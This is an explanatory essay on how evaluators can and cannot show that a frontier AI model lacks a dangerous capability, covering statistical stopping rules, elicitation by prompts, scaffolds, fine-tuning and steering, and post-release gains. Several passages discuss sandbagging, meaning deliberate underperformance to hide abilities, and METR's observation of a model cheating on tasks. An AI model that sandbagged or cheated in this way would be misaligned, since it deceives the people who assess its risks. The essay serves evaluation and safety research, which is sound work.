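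The guidelines are of little help here. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so a run that METR marks as failed may be a spurious failure, not evidence that the model lacks the ability. METR thought that the prompts and task wording could influence how often a model cheats, so part of the problem may be fixable. It treated none of the three figures as robust, but still concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

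METR still publishes evaluations of single models. The most recent one listed in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* is of Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026. It has also begun to assess whole companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI. Months of use by a developer's own engineers may reveal abilities that two weeks of testing would miss, though METR depends on the companies to tell it what they saw.

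## What a statistical test of absence establishes

METR's guidelines require someone to read each failed run and judge whether the failure was fixable. A statistical stopping rule doesn't depend on that judgement. Evaluators pick a success rate low enough to tolerate, then run the model until it has failed often enough to rule that rate out. Two teams applying the rule would need the same number of failures, and both could see when they had reached it.

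### Counting failures

Suppose an especially hard exercise requires the model to take control of a practice company's network. The evaluators fix one prompt and one scaffold, and the model fails every attempt. Let *p* be the chance it succeeds on any single attempt, and assume the attempts are independent. The chance of *n* failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)^n.

If *p* were 1%, the model would fail 299 times in a row slightly less than 5% of the time. After 299 failures, then, either the rate is below 1% or something with less than a one-in-twenty chance has happened. To find the highest rate still compatible with any run of failures, set (1 − *p*)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

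95% upper limit on the success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The 95% describes the procedure, meaning that whatever the true rate is, evaluators who use this formula will state a limit below it at most one time in twenty. With 298 failures the limit is just over 1%, and with 299 it is just under. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 failures. If each attempt costs $20 in computing, one such exercise costs about $60,000.

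Medical researchers have long used a shortcut for the same calculation, the rule of three, which puts the limit at roughly 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of drug studies, recommends it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. It also tells reviewers to ask how many patients the trial followed, for how long, and how thoroughly it checked for side effects. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients, so a trial that never tested anyone's liver could enrol thousands of people and still miss liver damage.

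The success rate that a test should rule out depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. At a success rate of 1%, someone who can make 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and at 0.1% the chance is still about 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore offers little reassurance about a break-in that a program can attempt all night. It offers more when each failure sets the attacker back by months of laboratory work.

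### Several abilities at once

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the claim that a model lacks a capability as a one-sided hypothesis test. Evaluators start by assuming that the model's success rate is at or above the safety threshold, and they may claim it is below the threshold only if their results would be unlikely on that assumption. If they instead assumed the capability was absent until the results showed otherwise, they could pass almost any model by running very few trials.

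Developers usually test for more than one ability, and each test adds a chance of error. Suppose a model can do ten dangerous things, each at a rate of exactly 1%, and the evaluators run 299 attempts at each. The chance that the model fails every attempt on at least one of the ten, and so wrongly passes that test, is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each of the ten gets 0.5% instead of 5%. Each test then requires 528 straight failures, or 5,280 attempts in all.

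| Success rate to rule out | Failures in a row for one ability | Failures in a row for each of ten abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 528 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,296 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 52,981 |

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive the statistician Simes's correction, which is usually less demanding. For some decisions, a developer needs no correction. If it will release the model only when all ten tests pass, and one of the abilities is present at 1%, that ability's test blocks the release at least 95% of the time. The correction matters when the developer publishes ten separate negative results and wants all of them to be true.

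### Allowing for a fluke

A test that requires every attempt to fail often doesn't clear models that are well below the threshold. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a model with a true success rate of 0.5%, half the threshold, gets through the 299 attempts without a success only about 22% of the time. Even a model at 0.1% succeeds at least once in about a quarter of such tests.

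The evaluators can allow for a fluke by planning a longer test. With 473 attempts, they can tolerate one success and still rule out a 1% success rate. Or they can use a sequential test, which lets them check the results after every attempt. The usual one is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in the 1940s.

In this test, evaluators choose two success rates, such as 1%, which they want to rule out, and 0.1%, which they would regard as close enough to absence. They keep a running number that starts at 1. A failure is slightly more likely at the lower rate, so each failure multiplies the number by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. A success is ten times more likely at the higher rate, so each success divides it by ten. If the number reaches 20, they stop and claim that the rate is below 1%. If the true rate is 1% or more, the number has at most a one-in-twenty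 chance of ever reaching 20. If the number falls low enough, they stop and report that they can't rule out the ability.

With no successes, this test ends after 332 failures, 30% sooner than the 473-attempt plan. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% has about a 72% chance of failing all 332 attempts. One success raises the requirement to 586 failures, so the test occasionally takes more attempts than the plan. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that when the ability is absent, their sequential version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed test with the same guarantees.

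Savings in trials can be larger in other kinds of test. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's method to checking whether an AI agent still passes 90% of its trials after a change. In its worked example, the expected number of trials falls from 109 to about 52 if the agent does. But no rule with a 5% error limit can allow the claim that a model's success rate is below 1% after fewer than 299 trials. A rule that allowed it after only 200 straight failures would pass a model with a 1% success rate at least 13% of the time.

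Evaluators who use sequential testing still need to fix the stopping rule beforehand. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of AI agents, warns that the standard guarantees fail for a team that watches a dashboard and stops when the number looks good. Suppose a team plans 299 attempts, sees one success, and decides to continue to 473 because a test of that length allows one success. Each test is sound by itself, but the team has given the model two chances to pass, which raises the risk of wrongly clearing a model with a 1% success rate from 5% to about 7.6%.

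### Negatives with too few attempts

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited negative findings were statistically underpowered. The evaluators had run too few trials for the thresholds implied by the policy claims made for those findings, even if every trial was well conducted.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the formula to eight public test suites. Most of them measure whether a model produces harmful answers rather than what it is able to do, though the formula is the same. Seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% rate, but none has enough to rule out 0.1%. A model that gave a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand on average would give none on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT 73% of the time, and none on the 520 prompts of AdvBench 59% of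 the time.

Developers could fix part of this without running more tests. Zero harmful answers to 520 prompts supports the claim that the rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174, and Kaur wants laboratories to publish that limit instead of just reporting zero. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent prompts, three times what Kaur assumes a laboratory could feasibly run. Kaur concludes that for behaviour this rare, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building a bigger benchmark.

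Extrapolation can estimate rates of unwanted behaviour that are too low for a small test to observe directly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each test query produces the behaviour, then uses the highest of these probabilities to predict how the risk grows as people send the model many more queries. This works only if the later queries resemble the ones in the test.

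### What counts as one attempt

All of these figures assume independent attempts, and evaluators can easily break that assumption without noticing. Suppose a model can solve one in every hundred exercises, always succeeding on those and always failing on the rest. The evaluators pick ten exercises at random and run each 30 times. If the 300 attempts were independent, 300 failures would be enough to rule out a 1% success rate. But repeating an exercise gives the same result each time, so the evaluators have effectively run only ten trials, and there is a 90% chance that the model can solve none of the ten exercises and fails all 300 attempts.

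Real tests are seldom this extreme, but repeated runs on similar tasks tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur uses a standard correction for this. If a test has groups of 25 related prompts and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, its effective size is 29% of its nominal size. 299 attempts then provide about as much evidence as 88 independent ones, and the evaluators would need over 1,000 attempts to support the claim that 299 independent attempts would support.

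Kaur uses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 as an example. It reported four problem cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the four cases were prompts, so a reader can't work out how often a user would receive a bad response.

The problem is worse for elicitation because good elicitation is adaptive. When an engineer reads a failed run, changes the scaffold and tries again, each attempt depends on the last. Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial, however many runs it contains, and a second trial would need someone else to start from scratch. So the 299 attempts have to come after the engineer has finished improving the method, with the prompt and scaffold fixed.

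### A method nobody ran

Suppose the scaffold in the network exercise shows the model only the first 200 lines of any command's output, and the password the model needs is always on line 340. The model fails all 3,000 runs, and the evaluators correctly report that its success rate with this scaffold is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. Another team then gives the same model a scaffold that can search long outputs, and the model succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts.

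The two results don't conflict, because each is about the success rate with one scaffold. Another 3,000 runs of the first scaffold would have failed for the same reason as the first 3,000, and the evaluators would have learned nothing more about *A(B, t)*, the best score from any method within the budget.

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove a more general limit on what finite tests can show. Evaluators can estimate average performance on a stated distribution of tasks from a finite sample, whatever the model's internals, but they can't in general certify a property that must hold for every case, because all of a model's errors can be in a small set of cases that nobody queried. The claim that no prompt or scaffold will bring out an ability is a claim about every case.

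A developer might try sampling attackers instead of attempts. If 299 people drawn at random from everyone who might misuse the model each tried their own approach and all failed, the developer could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such people would succeed. But nobody has a list of potential attackers to draw from, and the one attacker who matters may be much better than the rest.

A more practical step is to test the method on a model known to have the ability. If a scaffold draws out the ability in nine of ten campaigns on such a model, and produces a false success in only one of ten on models that lack it, then one failed campaign cuts the odds that the new model has the ability by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that an ordinary benchmark might need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. The password-locked models that METR suggested could serve as such controls.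 According to Kaur, almost no laboratory reports how often its method succeeds on a model known to have the ability. Success on the control also may not carry over to the new model, which may need a different scaffold or may be sandbagging when the control was not.

The count of failures is still useful. After 50 failures, a critic can say that the model was just unlucky and might have succeeded in another 50 attempts. After 3,000 independent failures, a critic has to argue that a different method would do better, and someone can then try that method. A commenter in the forum discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* took a similar view. The commenter wrote that being able to show that rates are below an acceptable threshold in more areas would improve on current practice but would not solve the elicitation problem.

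The formula also shows how a wider search loosens the limit for each scaffold. With 3,000 attempts, evaluators could run one scaffold 3,000 times and get a limit of 0.1%, or run ten scaffolds 300 times each and get a limit of 1% for each. With a hundred scaffolds at 30 attempts each, the limit for each is 9.5%. A team worried about the scaffold it hasn't thought to try should probably choose the hundred, even though the first report would look the most rigorous. A method that works 30% of the time would almost certainly succeed at least once in 30 attempts.

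## Why the possible methods cannot be exhausted

Trying a hundred scaffolds instead of ten lowers the chance of missing a good one, but a hundred is still a sample. The case against any stopping criterion that relies on failed attempts runs as follows:

1. Nobody can list every elicitation method, because people can vary prompts, tools, training data and combinations of these without end.
2. When the methods on a list fail, that is weak evidence about methods that are not on it.
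3. Therefore no finite number of failures sets an upper limit on what the model can do.

The endless list of methods is only a small problem by itself. Engineers can't test a bridge under every possible arrangement of vehicles, but they know from mechanics that a bridge that holds a very heavy load will hold lighter ones, so they test a few heavy loads and stop. Evaluators could do the same if they had a theory that ranked elicitation methods by strength, or a single method that beat all the others. Most of the dispute is about whether fine-tuning comes close enough to being that method.

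### Why no complete list exists

The number of possible prompts is finite, because a model can read only so many tokens at once, but there are far too many to test them all. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^100 such strings, and many prompts are thousands of tokens long.

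Scaffolds don't fall into a short list of types. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compared the source code of 13 open-source coding agents along 12 dimensions and found that their scaffolds are better described as mixtures of basic loops on continuous scales than as distinct designs. Even if each dimension had only five settings, there would be about 244 million combinations.

Evaluators can automate part of the search. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) proposes that one AI agent write other agents as program code and keep improving on the best of them. Because a program can express any prompt, tool or workflow, the search could in theory reach any scaffold. In a given week, the search will still cover only a tiny fraction of them, and it may settle on a design that is better than similar ones but much worse than one it hasn't tried.

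An evaluator who worked through prompts, scaffolds, test-time compute and fine-tuning would still have missed activation steering, a family of methods that changes the numbers a model computes as it runs but leaves the prompt and the model's weights alone. Researchers are still inventing versions of it. In November 2026, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) added one that targets selected attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens.

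### Where safety cases assume a complete list

Developers who argue that a model is safe because it is incapable need some version of the opposite claim. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues break the argument that a model can't help with cyberattacks into smaller claims. They say evaluators may get less out of a model than it can do, which is called under-elicitation, because they weren't rigorous enough or because the model was sandbagging. They also claim that these are all the key sources of under-elicitation, but leave this as "an assumption unsupported by evidence".

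Higher up, they also give no evidence for the claim that conventional and novel cyberattacks together cover every attack, because any attack that isn't conventional is novel by definition. One could make the claim about elicitation true in the same way, by counting everything except sandbagging as a lack of rigour. But then the developer would have to show that the evaluators were rigorous enough to have missed nothing important, which was the original problem.

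Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to meet much the same test as in METR's guidelines, and to see diminishing gains before they stop. They also suggest watching public leaderboards for AI agents to see which enhancements other people are using, though they concede that some people have reasons to hide their improvements. As a precaution, they would set capability thresholds conservatively. They say it often remains unclear how many evaluation set-ups would be enough, and call this kind of uncertainty perhaps the core challenge for such safety cases.

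*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions on which evaluation-based safety claims rest. For an existing model, evaluators must have thought of all the relevant threats, chosen proxy tasks that track the real dangers, and elicited the model's capabilities adequately. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want regulators to make developers publish such a list and justify each item. If outside experts found the justifications inadequate, development would have to stop.

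They think developers might be able to justify the assumption about elicitation for misuse if evaluators can fine-tune a version without safety training and the public gets only monitored access. They see no way yet to justify it for a model that might cause harm by itself. Evaluators would have to get close to the model's true limit, and someone else might know, or later find, a method that the evaluators don't know.

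A follow-up, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), goes further and argues that evaluations can't set upper bounds on capabilities at all, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation is optimal. It also argues that more thorough testing cannot remove this limit under current approaches.

Redwood Research's argument against underperformance also requires a complete list, in this case the developer's list of likely causes. That list is much shorter than a list of methods, and a reviewer can examine each entry. But the developer can't tell from the list whether a cause is missing.

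### What failures reveal about untried methods

Failures are good evidence that a model lacks a capability only if untried methods usually do about as well as the ones tried, and sometimes an untried method does far better. Barnett and Thiergart report that in the original tests on a cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write past the memory set aside for its data. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% with one attempt at each and all of them with several, a 20-fold gain.

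Other evidence suggests that elicitation methods often succeed and fail together. Che and colleagues took an open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used eight techniques to suppress its knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved versions along the way, for a total of 65 models. They attacked each with 11 methods, five that search for prompts and six that tamper with the model's weights or internal activations.

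Three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in how well the attacks worked. The researchers also used the results of other attacks to predict the best result any prompt-based attack would get on each model. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when the predictors were all prompt-based attacks and 0.83 when they included tampering. A correlation of 0.83 leaves about 30% of the variation unexplained.

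So several failures can be fairly good evidence that a similar method, such as another prompt, will also fail. They are probably much weaker evidence about a new kind of method. All 11 attacks were used to elicit knowledge for multiple-choice questions, and none gave the model tools, which have produced large gains on hacking tasks.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, makes failures even less informative. Ten failed methods normally count for more than one, since each might have overcome a different obstacle. If the model is sandbagging, all ten may have failed for the same reason, and an eleventh prompt would add almost no evidence. Redwood Research points out that sandbagging is risky for the model. If it sandbags on only a few tasks, its scores there look suspiciously low compared with the rest, and if it does so on many, ordinary training is more likely to remove the behavior.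 But evaluators can spot a suspiciously low score only if they know roughly what to expect, and they often don't know this for unusual abilities.

### Fine-tuning as a catch-all

Fine-tuning might remove the need to search for clever prompts. If a fine-tuned model always does at least as well as the original model with the best possible prompt, then one failed fine-tuning run shows that no prompt would work, even one nobody has thought of.

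Researchers can test this on password-locked models, which METR suggested for checking an elicitation procedure. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained a strong model with about seven billion parameters to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained the password. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, using the model's score with the password to measure how much there was to recover.

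They did this for writing code, solving mathematics problems, finding mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while the multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Examples from one subject usually unlocked others, even when each subject had a different password.

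The quality of the examples mattered more than the quantity. A locked model trained on examples from a weaker model outperformed that model but often remained far below its own hidden capability level, and more examples didn't help. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude model.

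When the researchers had no good examples, they used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model whenever it got an answer right. This recovered most of the model's ability to write code. It did worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that rarely solved a problem, which left few correct solutions to reward. The same problem may arise with dangerous abilities if no expert can demonstrate them and the model never shows them unprompted.

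*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several methods on locked models and recommended fine-tuning. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), the comparison showed that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code, and activation steering failed.

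Le and colleagues overturned part of that conclusion. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount to a model's internal activations in a chosen direction. Le and colleagues instead set the activation in that direction to the value it has when the model is answering honestly. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked scores on school science questions, compared with 90% to 103% for fine-tuning. On three of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, their method recovered 99%, 94% and only 44%.

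The reason ordinary steering failed limits what a failed attempt can show. Le and colleagues moved one small model's activation step by step from its locked value towards its unlocked value. Accuracy stayed at the locked level for more than half the distance, then rose sharply at about 61% of the way. An evaluator who had stopped halfway would have seen no improvement and no sign that any was close.

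Their method needs a few recordings of the model answering honestly, which they got by using the password. An evaluator facing a real hidden ability would have no password, and without it their method recovered only about 28% of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge. Their result is therefore stronger evidence that a small change can make a failed method succeed than that steering is a practical tool.

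Fine-tuning did not always recover hidden abilities either. Le and colleagues rebuilt a harder kind of locked model from the 2025 benchmark, one that also scrambles its internal activations when the password is missing. Fine-tuning and the other methods they tried recovered at most 19% of the performance gap. The model still had the ability, since its accuracy with the password was within four points of the original model's.

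Che and colleagues had more success fine-tuning against the same defence, a technique called representation rerouting. In their test, the defence had lowered the model's score on the biology questions from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. Fine-tuning on at most 128 examples raised the score by more than 30 points. The two teams used different models and tasks, and Le and colleagues had combined the defence with a password lock, so the results don't contradict each other. Together, they mean that a failed fine-tuning run isn't enough by itself to show that an ability is missing.

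The best evidence for fine-tuning as a catch-all also comes from Che and colleagues. The better of their two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of their five prompt-based attacks on 64 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning also matched or beat an attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept from the other researchers on 60 of the 65.

That makes fine-tuning a good but imperfect way to bound what untried prompts could do, at least for knowledge suppressed in a small model. Larger models may behave differently, and an ability that training never made easy to reach may be harder to recover than one that researchers have just hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues gave similar warnings about their own experiments. In a toy version, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards.

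Fine-tuning a model doesn't establish an upper limit on what it could do with a scaffold, because fine-tuning can't give it a web browser or a debugger. Evaluators can combine the two methods, but they then have to search for the right scaffold again.

Evaluators also have to search for the right training examples, and human examples may be poor ones. Redwood Research notes that on one set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained to work as the experts do might lose this advantage. Barnett and Thiergart point out that there are no examples to train on for a kind of software flaw that no person has discovered.

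### Attackers with limited means

Attackers can't try every method either. If a criminal gang has $200,000, evaluators can ignore any method that costs more than that. Barnett and Thiergart accept this for misuse, where evaluators need to consider only the capabilities that people can bring out rather than the system's full potential.

A budget limits how many methods the gang can try, but it rules out almost none of the possible methods. A 20-token prompt costs next to nothing to run, so the gang could afford to run nearly any one of the 10^100 possible prompts. Finding a good one is expensive. The limit a budget sets therefore depends on the cost of searching for a method as well as the cost of running it.

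These costs can be very different. Suppose a skilled team takes six months to build a scaffold that costs $10 a run. If the team keeps the scaffold to itself, evaluators can leave it out of their tests and still be right about what the gang can do, because the gang could not have built it. If the team publishes it, the gang can use it for $10 a run without doing the six months of work.

So the objection succeeds only if evaluators can estimate the resources a particular attacker would need for the search, and they have no agreed unit for measuring them. They may not even know what resources the most capable attackers have. Barnett and Thiergart note that information about states' capabilities is classified, and that inferences from public sources are limited.

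### Where eliciting ends and teaching begins

Even with unlimited money, evaluators could not measure a model's capabilities by trying every method, because training can give a model abilities it never had. With enough examples and computing, almost any model could pass almost any test. At the extreme, evaluators could replace all of a model's weights with those of a better model and call this fine-tuning. An unlimited search would give the same result for a weak model as for a strong one, because it would measure the training rather than the model.

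Prompts raise the same problem on a small scale. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some "reasonable" prompt elicits it, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself supply the ability. To test whether a model can translate French words, an evaluator may ask it to act as a professional translator but may not paste in a French–English dictionary. Most cases are less clear. For example, a prompt that explains how one kind of software flaw works could remind a model of something it learned in training or teach it something new.

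*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) holds that neither later training nor prompting can elicit an ability that a model did not acquire in pretraining, the initial training on very large amounts of data. This is close to true by definition if "elicit" means to bring out what is already there. It implies that each model has a limit in principle, but evaluators can't tell from it how high that limit is, or whether a particular gain came from the model or from the examples used in later training.

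Evaluators also can't tell from test scores whether an ability is hidden or absent. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) points out that both can produce the same score before fine-tuning, and that both can improve with more data. The difference matters for safety because people with few resources may be able to bring out a hidden ability, while teaching an absent one takes more information.

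Their proposal is to measure how much information the training puts into the model. Before the model trains on each example, they record how well it predicts the right answer. The cost of a prediction, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by the probability the model gave to the right answer. A pure guess among four options costs two bits, and a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. Then, for *n* examples:

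*EDL* = (total cost of the *n* answers, each predicted before training on it) − *n* × (average cost per new answer after training)

Excess description length (EDL) adds up how far a model's loss on each training example exceeds its final loss. Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, with a loss of 2 bits per answer, then train on 100 of them and finish at 0.2 bits. The first reaches that level after two examples, so its excess is 1.8 bits on each of the two and its EDL is 3.6 bits. The second improves steadily over all 100 examples, so its excess averages 0.9 bits and its EDL is 90 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the first almost certainly had the ability already.

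Learning the answer format can make the measure misleading, because it produces a quick early improvement that has little to do with the ability. The measure also does little to show that a model lacks an ability, because if fine-tuning fails, the excess is close to zero whether the ability was absent or the examples were bad.

The number of parameters that training has to change may be another clue. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands can recover 95%. So few parameters can't hold much new knowledge, which suggests that these gains probably draw on what the model already has. The gains that Che and colleagues recovered were probably of the same kind, since a single training step on 64 examples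 can hardly teach a model biology, yet it restored more than 25 points for six of the eight suppression techniques.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, separate elicitation from creation by what a model can practically produce within a finite budget. They consider reinforcement learning that rewards good answers and penalises moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, an answer with probability *p* before training and reward *R* has a probability after training proportional to *p* × e^(*R*/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty.

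Suppose a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, success earns a reward of 1, failure earns nothing, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of success by e^10, or about 22,000, which raises the success rate from 0.1% to about 96%. If the model had succeeded once in a billion attempts, the same training would raise its success rate to only about 0.002%. A large gain on a test can therefore be elicitation if the original model sometimes succeeded. Evaluators can check whether it did by giving the original model many more attempts.

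Some tasks need a long series of unlikely steps, such as breaking into several computers in turn, and the untrained model may never complete one. Li and Liu think that improving on such a task usually requires search, tools or outside information that opens up a new path, which is closer to creating an ability than to eliciting one. They stress that this distinction depends on the model, the sampling method and the computing budget. A model that fails in 100 attempts may succeed in a million, so the line between eliciting and teaching moves with the budget.

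An attacker has no reason to care whether a method draws out an ability the model already has or teaches it a new one. A release decision should depend on how much easier the harmful ability is to get with this model than with the alternatives. If this model needs ten training examples where freely available models would need ten million, releasing it adds a real danger. If it also needs ten million, withholding it achieves little. Evaluators could test whether their training budget is too generous by giving the same training to a much weaker model. If the weaker model also passes, the score reflects what the training supplied.

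## Methods discovered after a model is released

A model's weights stay the same after training, but *A(B, t)*, the best score anyone can get from them with budget *B* at date *t*, may keep rising. It rises when someone invents a better method or when a team publishes a scaffold it had kept private.

### Scores that rose while the weights stayed the same

Step-by-step prompting was an early example. Researchers described it in January 2022, and it needed no training, so people could use it at once on existing models. That March, OpenAI released a code-writing model, code-davinci-002, which solved 47.0% of the HumanEval programming exercises with one attempt at each. CodeT, a method introduced in July, had the model write many solutions and tests to check them, then picked the best solution to submit, which raised the score to 65.8%. Lifland, Becker and Campos compiled these figures in *Forecasting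 future gains due to post-training enhancements* and estimated that CodeT used roughly 100 times as much computing.

Some well-known jumps in score are between different models. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported 95% on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school hacking exercises, against 40% in a 2023 paper. The 40% was GPT-4's score, while the 95% came from GPT-4o with o1-preview making the plans.

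Their paper also has results for a single version of GPT-4o, dated 6 August 2024. It solved 30% of the exercises with one attempt per exercise and 50% with ten. The researchers then installed more tools and had the model write down its reasoning before each command, a technique called ReAct, and it solved 83%. It solved 92% with a planning step, five attempts, and up to 30 turns per exercise instead of ten. Memorised answers may have inflated all of these scores, since an agent got nine of the 85 exercises right when the researchers told it to submit answers without solving anything.

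ReAct dates from October 2022, almost two years before this version of GPT-4o. Most of the gain therefore came from methods that people already knew, and *A(B, t)* may barely have risen. A developer can avoid that kind of error by testing more thoroughly before release, but testing in March 2022 could not have included CodeT, which didn't exist yet.

Several more cases come from the ARC-AGI puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 5% of one test set with a direct prompt. It solved 43% when Ryan Greenblatt had it write thousands of small programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. The paper doesn't specify which version of GPT-4o produced each score, so this is only a probable case.

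The evidence is better for ARC-AGI-2, a harder set. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) verified that a scaffold from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% in late 2025. The scaffold uses refinement, in which the model proposes a solution, gets feedback and tries again. In February 2026, Imbue (2026) raised Kimi K2.5, a model with published weights, from 12.1% to 34.0% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The same month, Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reported that a 350-line agent raised GPT-5.2 by 10 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 20.

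Poetiq's scaffold also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Like many gains since late 2025, its gain came partly from a larger token budget, so it reflects both a higher *B* and a later *t*.

*A(B, t)* can rise substantially without extra spending on each task. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes an automated process that analyzes failed runs and proposes changes to the scaffold, also called a harness. It keeps a change only if the score doesn't fall on either of two sets of tasks. On AppWorld, where agents do everyday jobs in simulated apps, the process raised the GLM-5 model's score from 44.4% to 85.0% with the same tools and budget. This comparison excludes the cost of finding the scaffold.

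A good scaffold may also work on models it was not built for. *StarHarness* (2026) developed a scaffold using GPT-5.4, then froze it and tested it with other models. On ITBench, a set of IT operations tasks, Qwen3.5-27B went from 25.6% to 70.0% and GPT-5.5 from 50.8% to 78.7%. Every model in the comparison improved. Qwen3.5-27B has published weights, so anyone who downloaded it could use such a scaffold.

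### Measuring a later method in training compute

Gains on different tests are hard to compare, because 20 points on one may mean more than 20 points on another. In December 2023 Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute, the computing used to train the model, to get the same improvement without the new method. Measuring it takes four steps:

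1. Score a model trained with compute *C*, without the method.
2. Score the same model with the method.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute a model would need to reach the higher score without the method.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so for most methods they could calculate only a lower bound on the increase in training compute that would give the same improvement. In one case, researchers trained a verifier, a model that rates solutions, and submitted the best rated of 100 attempts at each mathematics problem. With the verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion that had used about 26 times as much training compute, so the verifier was worth more than a 26-fold increase.

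For a few methods they estimated the value by interpolation. A better way of training verifiers, which checks each step of a solution instead of just the answer, added 8 points on a mathematics benchmark. A model with 200 times the training compute had scored 20 points higher without it. Davidson and colleagues assumed that every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, which gives:

compute-equivalent gain = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

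Most of the surveyed methods improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a 20-fold increase would. These figures are lower bounds, not a range for the typical method. Fine-tuning for these methods typically cost less than 1% of the original training. By the survey's estimate, GPT-4's training compute cost around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000. Some methods had no upfront cost but made each answer up to 100 times as expensive.

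The unit is rough, because a high figure may mean that a method is very good, or only that extra training compute does little for that task. The estimates also vary widely between tests. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers, combined with taking the most common of many answers, was estimated at 6 on one mathematics benchmark and 1.2 million on another. Davidson and colleagues found some of these figures implausible.

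The estimates also depend on the choice of models. Davidson and colleagues put step-by-step prompting above 9 on many benchmarks, but they warned that this figure was inflated because their large model had received too little training for its size. Lifland and colleagues took an estimate of about 1.5 on several tasks from a paper that used better-trained models.

In March 2024 Lifland and colleagues used such figures to estimate that new methods add about a tenfold compute-equivalent gain a year, or between 4 and 40 times depending on how well the methods combine. They acknowledged that much of this rests on guesses, and their method did not hold test-time computing fixed. They asked readers not to take the number too seriously and suggested that future work track raw scores instead.

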